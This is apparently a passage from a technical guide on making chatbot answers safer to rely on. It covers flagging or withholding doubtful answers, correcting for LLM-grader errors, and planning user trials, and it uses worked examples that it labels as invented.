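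Eight of the 18 participants said the explanations were too long or repetitive, and one said the most important part was why the system flagged a claim as doubtful. Participants followed the suggested action in just under half of their checks, but more than half of the participants said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a page. A short statement of the doubt is therefore probably more useful than a detailed recommendation.

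### What unmarked text suggests

Marking some claims can make the others look safe, which lowers the reduction factor, as described earlier. A display that saves time by narrowing people's attention therefore also makes them more dependent on its recall. Some participants who used U-Lens said they had read the unmarked text less carefully, and one said that if U-Lens failed to mark an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

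Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level shading raised agreement with the AI in the medical experiment because it gave people local reassurance. If a few words are dark red, the rest of the reply may seem to have passed a check. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps didn't agree with the AI any more often, but they seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

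Green marks make the reassurance explicit. In the car experiment, the group with both colours did about as well on the third task as the group with only red, and the green marks slowed people down on the easy tasks. The main danger of green marks is that a model will give one to an error it is confident in. The experiment couldn't reveal this danger because the model's errors on the third task usually had low probabilities. It seems best for a protocol that flags doubtful answers to leave the others unmarked.

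### Explanations and sources

Most chatbots show an explanation with each answer, and many add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant saw eight kinds of reply from a fictional AI: right and wrong answers, with an explanation, sources, both or neither. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly.

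| Reply | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right | Time when wrong | Time when right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 78% | 67% | 53 seconds | 63 seconds |
| With an explanation | 83% | 78% | 63 seconds | 65 seconds |
| With sources | 68% | 73% | 83 seconds | 74 seconds |
| With both | 77% | 80% | 86 seconds | 78 seconds |

(People accepted bare answers more often when they were wrong because the questions were ones where the wrong answer seemed more plausible.)

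Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but much less when there was also an explanation. Both made people more confident in wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose from 4.9 with a bare answer to 5.6 with an explanation and sources.

The sources had little effect partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those who did took about a minute longer, and they answered correctly 37% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click. So even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link to a general page evidently isn't enough, so a program should link to the passage that settles the question.

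Showing sources on every answer also takes up a lot of time. In the running example, adding sources to replies that already have explanations would add about 14 seconds per question if people behaved as they did in this experiment. Over 1,000 questions, users would spend almost four more hours and accept about five fewer wrong answers, which is roughly 50 minutes per error avoided. The estimate is rough because the questions were unusually hard, but it suggests that prominent sources belong only on flagged answers.

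Explanations can reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The two groups contained different questions, so other features may have contributed to the gap. A program can search for contradictions and point them out, which Kim and colleagues also recommend.

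### A rule for short answers

A short answer usually contains one fact that matters, so the program only has to decide whether to mark the whole answer. A check takes time c. It pays off only if the answer is wrong, the user would otherwise have accepted it and the check reveals the error. If L is the loss from a wrong answer, a₀ the usual acceptance rate for wrong answers and d the chance that a check reveals an error, a mark is worth showing when

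(1 − p) × a₀ × d × L > c

This is Chow's rule adjusted for how users behave. The share of users who act on a mark isn't in the rule because it scales the gains and losses equally. If many users ignore a mark, the threshold stays the same, but the mark achieves less.

For the traveller asking about the Louvre, c is one minute and L is 100 minutes. If a₀ is 0.8 and checking the museum's website reveals an error 90% of the time, a mark is worth showing when the chance of error is above 1.4%. For the person settling an argument over dinner, who would lose only two minutes, the chance of error must be above 69%. If checks revealed only half of the errors, as might happen with the medical questions, no mark would be worth showing at dinner.

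The time budget also limits how many answers the program can flag. With the 9 seconds per question that shorter replies saved in the earlier example, it can flag at most 10%. The program should allow time for every user to check the flagged answers, even though many won't. Otherwise, the most careful users will spend more time than they did before.

The earlier design with two models in parallel flags 96 of 1,000 answers, which is just within this budget. The flagged answers include 56 of the 80 wrong ones. The table compares marking those answers with withholding them. Its figures rest on the assumptions that half of the users act on a mark, that a check reveals 90% of errors and that 5% of the answers users find on their own are wrong.

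| What the program does with flagged answers | Wrong answers accepted | Reduction factor | Time added per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (unverified use) | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Marks them | 44 | 1.5 | about 4 seconds |
| Withholds them and names a source | 24 | 2.7 | about 9 seconds |

Marking and withholding both take about 3.6 minutes of user time per error avoided, so marking isn't more efficient if people decide at random whether to check. But users probably decide based on how much depends on the answer, which gives marking an advantage. When the program has information that a mistake would be serious, it should withhold the answer, because the user might accept a marked answer without checking it.

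The mark should be one sentence that names the doubtful fact and a way to check it. For example, the program could write, "The Louvre closes on Mondays, but I'm not sure about the day, which you can check on the museum's website," and link directly to the opening hours. This sentence expresses doubt in the first person, gives the user a check that is likely to work, and takes a few seconds to read. A percentage would add little, since people can't tell whether 80% is low for that model.

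### A rule for long answers

In a long reply, the program should mark whole claims instead of single words and rank them by (1 − p) × L, so that a doubtful closing day comes before a doubtful construction date. The time budget determines how many claims to mark. Checks in the U-Lens experiment took about 2.7 minutes each, including the time to write down a judgement. If a shorter reply saves a minute of reading and a check takes 2.5 minutes, the time saved over five replies covers two checks. Most long replies should therefore have no marks, and few should have more than one.

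Sometimes more claims will exceed the doubt threshold than the user has time to check. Marking them all would repeat the problem with word-level shading, so the program can remove doubtful claims the user doesn't need or replace them with broader ones that the sampled answers support. If the remaining claims are still too doubtful, it should withhold that part of the reply and show where to find the information.

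A reply with marks also needs a short note that unmarked claims may be wrong. Replies without marks don't need the note, because nothing in them makes some claims look safer than others. People should also take longer to start ignoring the note if they see it less often. Nobody has tested such a note on AI replies, and it may have little effect.

The table puts the two rules together. The rules draw on separate experiments, several of which used old models, so a designer should treat them as a starting point.

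| Decision | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to mark | The whole answer, if the expected benefit of a check exceeds its cost | The claims with the highest (1 − p) × L that also pass this test |
| How many marks | No more answers than users have time to check | No more claims than users have time to check, often none |
| What the mark contains | The doubtful fact, first-person doubt and a link to the passage that settles it | The same for each claim, including any contradiction within the reply |
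| What to do with the rest | Leave it plain, without green marks or confidence scores | Leave it plain, with a note in replies that contain marks |
| When a mark isn't enough | Withhold the answer and name a source if a mistake would be costly | Remove or broaden doubtful claims, or withhold that part of the reply |

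## Testing the whole protocol on logged questions

The steps described so far fit together into one procedure, which a designer can run on stored questions before any user sees an answer.

1. The program sends the question with the standing instruction. The model gives a short answer and states its confidence.
2. The program computes an uncertainty score from the stated confidence, or from whichever signal did best on the designer's own questions.
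3. If the score is below the threshold, the program releases the answer without a mark.
4. If it is above the threshold, a second stage begins. A different model answers the same question without seeing the first answer, and the program searches documents for the doubtful fact.
5. If the second stage supports the first answer, the program releases it. If a document supports a different answer, the program releases that one instead. Otherwise it withholds the answer and names the best place to look.

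### A worked run

All numbers in this run are invented. The plain model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong. The score flags 200 answers, 64 of them wrong, which requires an AUROC of about 0.91. That is higher than the 0.86 in the earlier example and higher than most measured scores reach.

| What happens to the answer | Wrong at first | Right at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released without a flag | 16 | 784 |
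| Flagged, then released unchanged | 8 | 110 |
| Flagged, then corrected | 30 | – |
| Flagged, then withheld | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 80 | 920 |

Users now receive 24 wrong answers instead of 80, and 924 right ones instead of 920. They get no answer to 52 questions. If they still accept 80% of the wrong answers they see, accepted errors fall from 64 to 19.2, a factor of 3.3. If they answer the 52 questions themselves and get 5% wrong, that adds 2.6 errors and lowers the factor to 2.9.

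Looking up the 52 withheld answers at 90 seconds each adds an average of 4.7 seconds per question, an 8% increase if unverified use takes 60 seconds. Waiting for the second stage adds about 2 seconds on average, as before. The 9 seconds that shorter replies saved in the earlier example would offset both delays.

The most generous assumption is that the second stage never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If it did this to 5 of the 110 right answers counted as confirmed, users would receive 29 wrong answers and the factor would be 2.8.

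### Which change would help most

The next table halves each weakness of the protocol in turn, and then tries a looser definition of doubt with the same score.

| Change | Wrong answers released | Reduction factor | Lookup time added per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 3.3 | 4.7 seconds |
| The second stage withholds 13 right answers instead of 26 | 24 | 3.3 | 3.5 seconds |
| The second stage lets 4 wrong answers pass instead of 8 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 seconds |
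| The score misses 8 wrong answers instead of 16 | 17 | 4.7 | 4.8 seconds |
| The program flags 300 answers instead of 200 | 18 | 4.5 | 6.5 seconds |

(The last two rows assume that the second stage handles the newly flagged answers as it handled the others.)

A better score helps most, because two-thirds of the released errors never reach the second stage. But flagging 300 answers with the existing score helps almost as much and adds less than two seconds per question, so it is probably the first thing to try.

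None of these changes comes close to a tenfold cut. Even if a perfect score sent all 80 wrong answers to the second stage, 10 would pass. A perfect second stage would still leave the 16 that the score missed, a fivefold cut. A tenfold cut needs large improvements in both the score and the second stage.

### Choosing the questions

The test questions should be a random sample of what users asked over several weeks. Logs also contain requests with no right answer, such as drafting an email, so the designer should write down a rule for excluding these before looking at any results. If a question depends on earlier messages, the test should include those messages too. A question that 40 people asked should count 40 times, since 40 people would have received the answer.

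Synthetic errors are a poor substitute for real ones in testing. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that compares the meaning of an answer with the retrieved documents. The detector caught 94% of synthetic errors with no false alarms. It caught the same share of errors in a set of real hallucinations, but also flagged every correct answer. Even when set to catch only about 80% of the real errors, it flagged 90% of the correct answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found that none of six language models detected hallucinations in real chatbot conversations well enough to rely on.

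The designer needs three separate sets of questions: one for choosing the prompt and the score, the calibration set for choosing the threshold, and a test set to run once at the end. Splitting the log at random isn't enough, because "When is the Louvre closed?" could land in one set and "Is the Louvre open on Tuesdays?" in another. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) avoided this by splitting 1,400 questions into two halves that shared no people, places or other entities. Keeping entities separate matters most if the protocol has a fitted part, such as a probe, that could memorize facts about the Louvre.

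Two people should then establish each right answer independently, noting the source and the date, and a third should settle disagreements. The answer keys of public tests contain many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular tests to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. They found that leading models still failed some simple problems, and that the faulty labels had hidden these failures. In a test on logged questions, it's better to keep the ambiguous ones and report them separately, because users ask them.

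The errors that matter most are among the unflagged questions, so establishing answers only for the flagged ones would miss them. If the designer checked 200 of the 800 unflagged answers, they would expect to find about 4 errors but could find 2 or 7 by chance, which would put the estimate for all 800 at 8 or 28.

As with recalibration, a new model's answers have to be graded again, but the answer key can be reused. In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict which maths problems it could solve, using labels made before the training. One form of training left the model with only 13% of its original maths performance, so the labels no longer matched what it could solve.

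### When the grader makes mistakes

A language model can grade thousands of answers against the key in minutes, but a grader that is wrong on 1% of answers can't establish an error rate of 0.8%. Suppose it grades 1,000 released answers, reports 8 errors and makes 10 grading mistakes. If all 10 were wrong answers that it marked correct, there are really 18 errors. If 8 were correct answers that it marked wrong and 2 were wrong answers that it marked correct, there are only 2. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.8%.

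Actual graders are wrong more often than that. Zhang and colleagues compared five of them with human grades on 300 answers and found 91% to 95% agreement. Graders with similar agreement made opposite mistakes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rejected 25 right answers and wrongly accepted one response, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected one right answer and wrongly accepted 21 responses.

Grading mistakes can also hide most of a protocol's benefit. If a grader misgrades 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones in the worked run, it will count about 122 errors for the plain model and 69 for the protocol. Errors will then appear to fall by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.3.

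Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. Let p be the share of answers the grader accepts, s the share of right answers it accepts, and t the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

corrected accuracy = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example, the grader accepts 879 of the 948 released answers, so p is 92.7%. With s and t at 95%, the corrected accuracy is 97.5%, which matches the true accuracy. But s and t have to be estimated from a sample that people have graded, and the result is very sensitive to s when most answers are right. If the estimate of s is 94% instead of 95%, the estimated error rate drops from 2.5% to 1.4%. People would have to grade about 7,300 right answers to estimate s to within half a percentage point.

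When error rates are low, it takes much less work to have a person recheck every answer the grader rejects. In the example, that means 69 answers, or about three and a half hours at three minutes each. The person would find about 23 of the 24 real errors and clear the other 46 answers. This recheck doesn't catch wrong answers that the grader accepted. To estimate how many it accepted, the designer can give the grader a sample of answers already known to be wrong. If the grader rejects all 59 answers in a sample of that size, it probably misses fewer than 5% of such errors. The sample should come from the errors that the protocol releases, because an error that has passed two checks is probably plausible enough to fool some graders.

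For the same reason, people need to check a sample from each system in the comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured graders by the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's. When Fiedler applied one correction to both models, the better model could appear worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to confirm the wrong ranking.

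### How the grader changes the ranking of scores

The choice between uncertainty scores also depends on the grader, and several critiques from 2025 argue that this makes published comparisons unreliable. Many of those comparisons used ROUGE, which grades an answer by the words it shares with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated some of them with GPT-4o mini as the grader. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.58. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the original, it is 31%.) But for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

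Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why grading mistakes affect some uncertainty scores more than others. Mistakes unrelated to the score only pull its AUROC toward 0.5. But some word-overlap graders mark down long answers, and the probability of a whole answer also falls with its length. That probability then seems to predict wrong answers when it is only predicting the grader's mistakes. The same could happen if one model both states its confidence and grades the answers, so it seems safest to use a grader from a company whose models play no part in the protocol.

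Even random grading mistakes matter when few answers are wrong. In the worked run, a grader that misjudged a random 5% of answers would lower the measured AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that yields 0.87, but it applies to sets in which half of the answers are wrong.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also showed that choosing the grader after seeing the results can easily make a method look better than it is. A score based on the least probable token ranked among the three best methods on 12.5% of the question sets with their reference grading, and on 50% with whichever grader gave it the best result. They recommend computing the AUROC separately with several graders and averaging the results. Using four graders roughly halves the random variation. The designer should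 choose the grader or graders before seeing the results.

Language models still seem to be the best automatic graders. Santilli and colleagues found that these models agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, and Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 after testing six sets of hallucination metrics on 37 models. But the grading instructions need care, because counting a refusal as a hallucination, as in *The Illusion of Progress*, would penalize a protocol for withholding a wrong answer.

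### What to compare the protocol with

A lower error rate alone is weak evidence that a protocol works, because withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong answers released. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models. The first answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Wrong answers make up 0.05% of all questions for the first and 8% for the second, but the second might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore requires both systems to answer the same share of questions.

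The table shows this idea applied to the worked run. Each version uses the same 1,000 questions, and the second stage handles right and wrong answers as before.

| Version | Wrong answers released | Right answers released | Withheld | Lookup time added per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 80 | 920 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole protocol | 24 | 924 | 52 | 4.7 seconds |
| 200 flags placed at random | 66 | 892 | 42 | 3.8 seconds |
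| No second stage (withholds all flagged answers) | 16 | 784 | 200 | 18 seconds |
| No score (every answer goes to the second stage) | 10 | 782 | 208 | 19 seconds |

With random flags, the reduction factor is only 1.2, so most of the benefit comes from the score's ability to find errors. Removing the second stage raises the factor from 3.3 to 5 but nearly quadruples the time users spend on lookups. Removing the score raises the factor to 8 and takes users about the same amount of time. The figures for that version probably understate how many right answers would be confirmed, since a second model should confirm more of them on easy questions.

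Real systems sometimes fail these simple comparisons. Another version of Qwen3-4B that Yang and colleagues trained chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions about which problems to solve were right, while a program that always chose to solve the problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. In *HALLMARK*, a conventional citation checker raised false alarms on 5.1% of valid entries when it judged every entry. When it declined to judge about 14% of entries, it raised false alarms on 5.6% of the valid ones it judged.

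Answer length is another baseline that takes little computation. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that it can perform about as well as elaborate uncertainty scores, while Santilli and colleagues found that it came last when language models did the grading. The two papers used different models and questions, so a designer should include it in the test. If length does as well as ten repeated samples, the samples aren't worth generating.

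A stronger model that costs as much per question as the protocol is the alternative most likely to make the protocol unnecessary. If such a model gets only 30 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the protocol's 24 errors are a small improvement for 4.7 seconds of lookups. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model could compete with the protocol. When they trained models for accuracy without changing how they withheld answers, the error rate at the same coverage fell in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 percentage points on average. The designer can also use the stronger model inside the protocol, but should then compare the protocol with that model alone.

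The protocol also needs to be tested with only the standing instruction removed, because that instruction is the easiest part to add and may account for most of the reduction in accepted wrong answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a system that combines an instruction to abstain with a separate mechanism for blocking answers. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations on the test. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full system lowered the rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one answer on the 50-question test set and two on the 100-question set. Abstaining was the right response to every question in the larger set, so a program that never answered would have scored 100%. A test set drawn from the log avoids this problem because most of its questions have answers.

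The wording of the instruction has to stay the same across all versions. *HALLMARK* reports that a change of wording raised the share of citations Claude Sonnet was uncertain about from 2.0% to 8.7%.

### What to report

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) define the generalized risk as the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. It equals the effective risk if users accept every answer. To compare scores, they recommend averaging the generalized risk over all thresholds. The usual summary averages the selective risk instead, which gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. Switching to their measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. For a finished protocol, the generalized risk at the chosen threshold matters more than the average.

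| What to report | In the worked run |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong answers released, as a share of all questions | 2.4%, down from 8% |
| Coverage | 94.8% |
| Reduction factor at constant acceptance, with its margin of error | 3.3 (about 2.4 to 4.9) |
| Wrong answers corrected, withheld and released | 30, 26 and 24 |
| Right answers withheld | 26 |
| Right answers replaced with wrong ones | 0 |
| User time added | 4.7 seconds for lookups, plus any wait for the second stage |

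The margin of error is wide because it depends on the 80 wrong answers, not on the 1,000 questions. Ten times as many questions would narrow it to about 3.0 to 3.7. Results should also include the model versions, the test date, the exact instruction, and how often people overruled the grader. A timeout or unreadable output from the program counts as a withheld answer, since the user gets nothing.

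When the model itself declines to answer, its reply doesn't show whether it would have been right. Zong and colleagues solved this by asking for a best guess after every abstention. The guesses show how many errors the instruction to abstain prevented and how many correct answers it blocked. In the live protocol, users never see the guesses.

The severity of the remaining errors can affect the result more than their number. Suppose 8 of the plain model's 80 errors would each waste 100 minutes of users' time and the other 72 would each waste 2 minutes. If the protocol removes mostly minor errors and leaves 24, 6 of them serious, the total loss falls only 1.5-fold, from 944 minutes to 636, although the number of errors falls 3.3-fold. A rater who doesn't know which version released each error should therefore judge how much harm it would do.

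Results by topic should include counts as well as percentages, because a topic with few answers can look safe by chance. A designer who finds two or three errors in such a topic should collect more questions about it before deciding whether the protocol can handle the topic or should always send its questions to a search.

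## Running a trial with users against unverified use

A test on logged questions can count the wrong answers a protocol releases, but it relies on assumptions about how many of them users accept and how long users take. In the worked run, the factor of 3.3 holds only if users still accept 80% of the wrong answers they see. A trial with users can measure both the acceptance rate and the time. It has to show that users accept fewer wrong answers with the protocol and don't spend more time, because it is easy to achieve one by giving up the other.

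### The arms

| Arm | What participants get | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified use | The plain model's usual replies | The baseline for risk and time |
| Plain warning | The same replies, each with a sentence saying that AI can be wrong | Shows what a reminder achieves without an uncertainty score |
| Protocol | Short answers, some marked and some withheld | Shows the effect of the whole procedure |

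The warning arm matters because a warning takes almost no effort to add. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a fixed disclaimer improved people's judgement on reasoning questions more than highlighting did, so the protocol may not beat a warning.

If the protocol saves time through shorter replies, a fourth arm should get the short replies without the rest of the protocol. Otherwise the trial can't show whether the checks take time that the shorter replies offset.

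People in every arm should be free to check answers as they normally would. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, which kept the measurements clean but meant that nobody could look something up after a warning. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), a test of a Microsoft tool for system administrators, instead let both groups use web searches and other AI tools.

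Some people in the unverified arm will check a few answers. The designer should report how many did but keep them in the comparison. Removing them would leave only the less careful people in that arm, while the protocol arm would still include careful ones.

### Assigning people or questions

The software can assign each person to one arm, or assign each question separately so that everyone sees some answers with the protocol and some without. Assigning by question compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in skill and speed between people from the comparison.

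In its trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the programmer could use AI. METR had first tried to balance the two conditions within blocks of tasks, but the programmers' task lists were too short.

A follow-up trial became harder to run as AI tools improved. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the programmers kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks the trial probably underestimated how much AI speeds up work.

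A chatbot trial could have the same problem if people bring their own questions and drop the ones whose answers the protocol withholds. The software should therefore record each question before it assigns an arm, and the analysis should count every recorded question.

Assigning by question has another drawback when the protocol uses flags. Each person sees some unflagged answers that passed the protocol's check and others that were never checked, and can't tell which are which. A missing flag will therefore probably reassure them less than it would in real use. Flags on some answers may also make people warier of the rest, which would lower the risk in the baseline.

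Assigning by person avoids this mixing, so it is better for the main comparison. However, METR points out that it gives less statistical power and makes refusals to take part a bigger problem. Assigning by question still suits changes that users can't see, such as replacing one second-stage model with another.

### Outcomes to fix in advance

Before collecting any data, the designer should write down the outcomes, the analysis and the rules for excluding people. Bo and colleagues registered such a plan publicly.

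Effective risk must be calculated as a share of all questions, and the count should include wrong answers that people find elsewhere after the protocol withholds its own. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that AI misled people 1.7% of the time, but this covers only cases in which they had been right at first. Shaw and Nave's figure of about 80% is a share of the faulty answers people consulted. The two figures have different denominators, and neither is an effective risk.

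The trial should also count correct answers obtained, again as a share of all questions, so that a protocol can't do well merely by withholding answers.

User time runs from when a person sends the question until they settle on an answer or give up. If people in the worked run abandoned half of the 52 withheld questions after 10 seconds, the added time would fall from 4.7 seconds per question to 2.6, even though those people would be worse off. The designer should therefore report how many questions people abandon in each arm, and repeat the analysis counting a full lookup time for each abandoned question.

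Timing is less reliable when people do several things at once. METR found that programmers struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while their AI agents were running. Liu and colleagues used a browser extension that logged clicks, pastes, pauses of three seconds and switches to other windows. Such a log could help separate time spent checking from time spent distracted. But their participants worked under a time limit, and a trial that measures time shouldn't set one.

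For some tasks, the Microsoft trial compared times only among people who answered correctly. This would be unfair to a protocol, because it would count the time users spend on lookups to get some correct answers, but leave out users without the protocol who may quickly accept a wrong answer to the same question. For other tasks, the trial estimated how much longer people without the tool would have needed to match the accuracy of those with it. That estimate is a useful secondary result, but the claim that a protocol adds no time covers all questions, including those answered incorrectly.

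Excluding participants can also change the result. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 275 people and excluded 83 for failing screening or attention checks. Such exclusions are common in online experiments, but inattentive people may accept the most wrong answers, so a designer should report effective risk with and without the excluded participants.

### How many questions the risk comparison needs

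Suppose that people answer 1,000 questions in each arm and accept 64 wrong answers under unverified use and 6 under the protocol. The reduction factor is 10.7, but it depends heavily on those 6 errors. For x₁ and x₂ accepted errors among n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard error of the factor's logarithm is

√(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Here the standard error of the log error ratio is 0.42, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25 for the ratio. With 10,000 questions per arm and 640 errors against 64, the ratio is 10 and the interval is about 8 to 13.

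These intervals assume that every question is independent of the others. In practice, one person may accept nearly everything while another checks nearly everything. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 1,000 questions in each arm then give as much information as about 345 independent ones, and the interval for the ratio of 64 to 6 widens to between 2.6 and 44. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.2 when they planned their trial, which would raise the factor to 4.8.

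Adding people therefore helps more than adding questions per person. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 questions from one person are worth 6.9 independent ones, and even 1,000 would be worth fewer than 10.

The trial also needs many questions. Bo and colleagues used only two reasoning questions, and Villavicencio and colleagues used eight medical ones, so one unusually convincing error could have strongly affected the results. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. It is better to draw each person's questions at random from a large pool of logged questions, and to allow for differences between questions in the analysis.

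### Testing that the protocol adds no time

Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their groups, but that doesn't show the times were equal. They had 48 people per group and eight questions per person. If the logarithm of time had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the within-person correlation was 0.2, as they assumed, even identical observed averages would have been compatible with a true increase of about 12%.

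A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the protocol adds an unacceptable amount of time, and checks whether the data rule this out. The designer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable increase in time, such as 5%, and computes a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the increase. The protocol passes if that limit is below the margin.

The margin has to be fixed in advance, because a generous one chosen afterwards would let almost any protocol pass. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) set the margin for a similar test at $0.05, based on pilot data and a judgement about what difference would matter in practice. If an ordinary question takes 60 seconds, a 5% margin allows 3 extra seconds.

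For a standard deviation σ in log time, a margin M, a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power, the required number of independent observations per arm is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² / [ln(1 + M)]²

With σ at 0.6, a 5% margin requires about 1,870 observations and a 10% margin about 490. The formula assumes the protocol adds no time. If it adds 2%, showing that the increase is below 5% requires about 5,300 observations.

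A test on log time can also miss part of the increase, because it compares typical times rather than totals. Suppose every question takes 60 seconds and the protocol adds a 90-second lookup to 5.2% of them. Total time rises by 7.8%, but the average log time rises by the equivalent of only 4.9%. The designer should therefore also test the average time in seconds. If times follow the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution, this takes about 2,140 observations for a 5% margin.

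| What the trial has to show | Independent questions per arm | With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.1 | People per arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reduction factor above 5, if the true factor is 10 | 2,190 | 6,340 | about 320 |
| An increase in typical time below 5% | 1,870 | 5,420 | about 270 |
| An increase in typical time below 10% | 490 | 1,420 | about 70 |
| A loss of correct answers below 2 percentage points, from 92% | 2,280 | 6,600 | about 330 |

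(All rows use a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power.)

The table may underestimate how many people are needed to compare times, since slow readers are slow on every question. If the correlation between a person's times on different questions is 0.3, the 5% margin would require about 630 people per arm. One remedy is to have everyone answer a few questions before assignment and adjust for their speed. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, METR made a similar adjustment, using programmers' own estimates of how long each task would take without AI.

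The protocol has to pass both the risk test and the time test. If a protocol that meets both goals has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the two results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Planning for a 90% chance on each test raises this to 81% and takes about 39% more questions.

### Why trials with many wrong answers mislead

Researchers often make half of the answers wrong so they can recruit fewer participants, as Bo and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues did. This gives precise figures for how people treat wrong answers, but it can also change how participants behave.

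The best evidence comes from studies of people searching images for rare targets. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A likely reason, described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and so miss more of them.

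Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than when they viewed the same cases in a session where cancer was common.

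Reading a chatbot's answer isn't the same as searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ. If people respond the same way to chatbot answers, a trial in which half the answers are wrong will make them check more than they normally would. The trial will then underestimate how often they accept errors under unverified use and overestimate how long they take.

A good protocol also makes errors rarer, which could make users less watchful. If users in the worked run therefore accepted 90% of wrong answers instead of 80%, the reduction factor would fall from 3.3 to 3.0.

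Feedback can give people a false impression of how common errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells in images, some with feedback and some without. In every group, cancerous cells made up 20% of the images without feedback. When their share of the images with feedback was increased from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. Practice questions in a trial should therefore contain errors at the natural rate, and the software shouldn't tell people after each question whether they were right.

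Visual search studies give mixed support for deliberately showing users more errors to keep them alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites tests of seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

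### Reweighting to natural rates

A trial can include extra wrong answers if the analysis corrects for them. The designer measures how often users accept answers and how long they take, separately for right and wrong answers with and without a flag, then weights each result by how common that kind of answer is in the log. The table applies this method to the earlier design that flags 96 of 1,000 answers, using invented results from a trial that showed all four kinds equally often.

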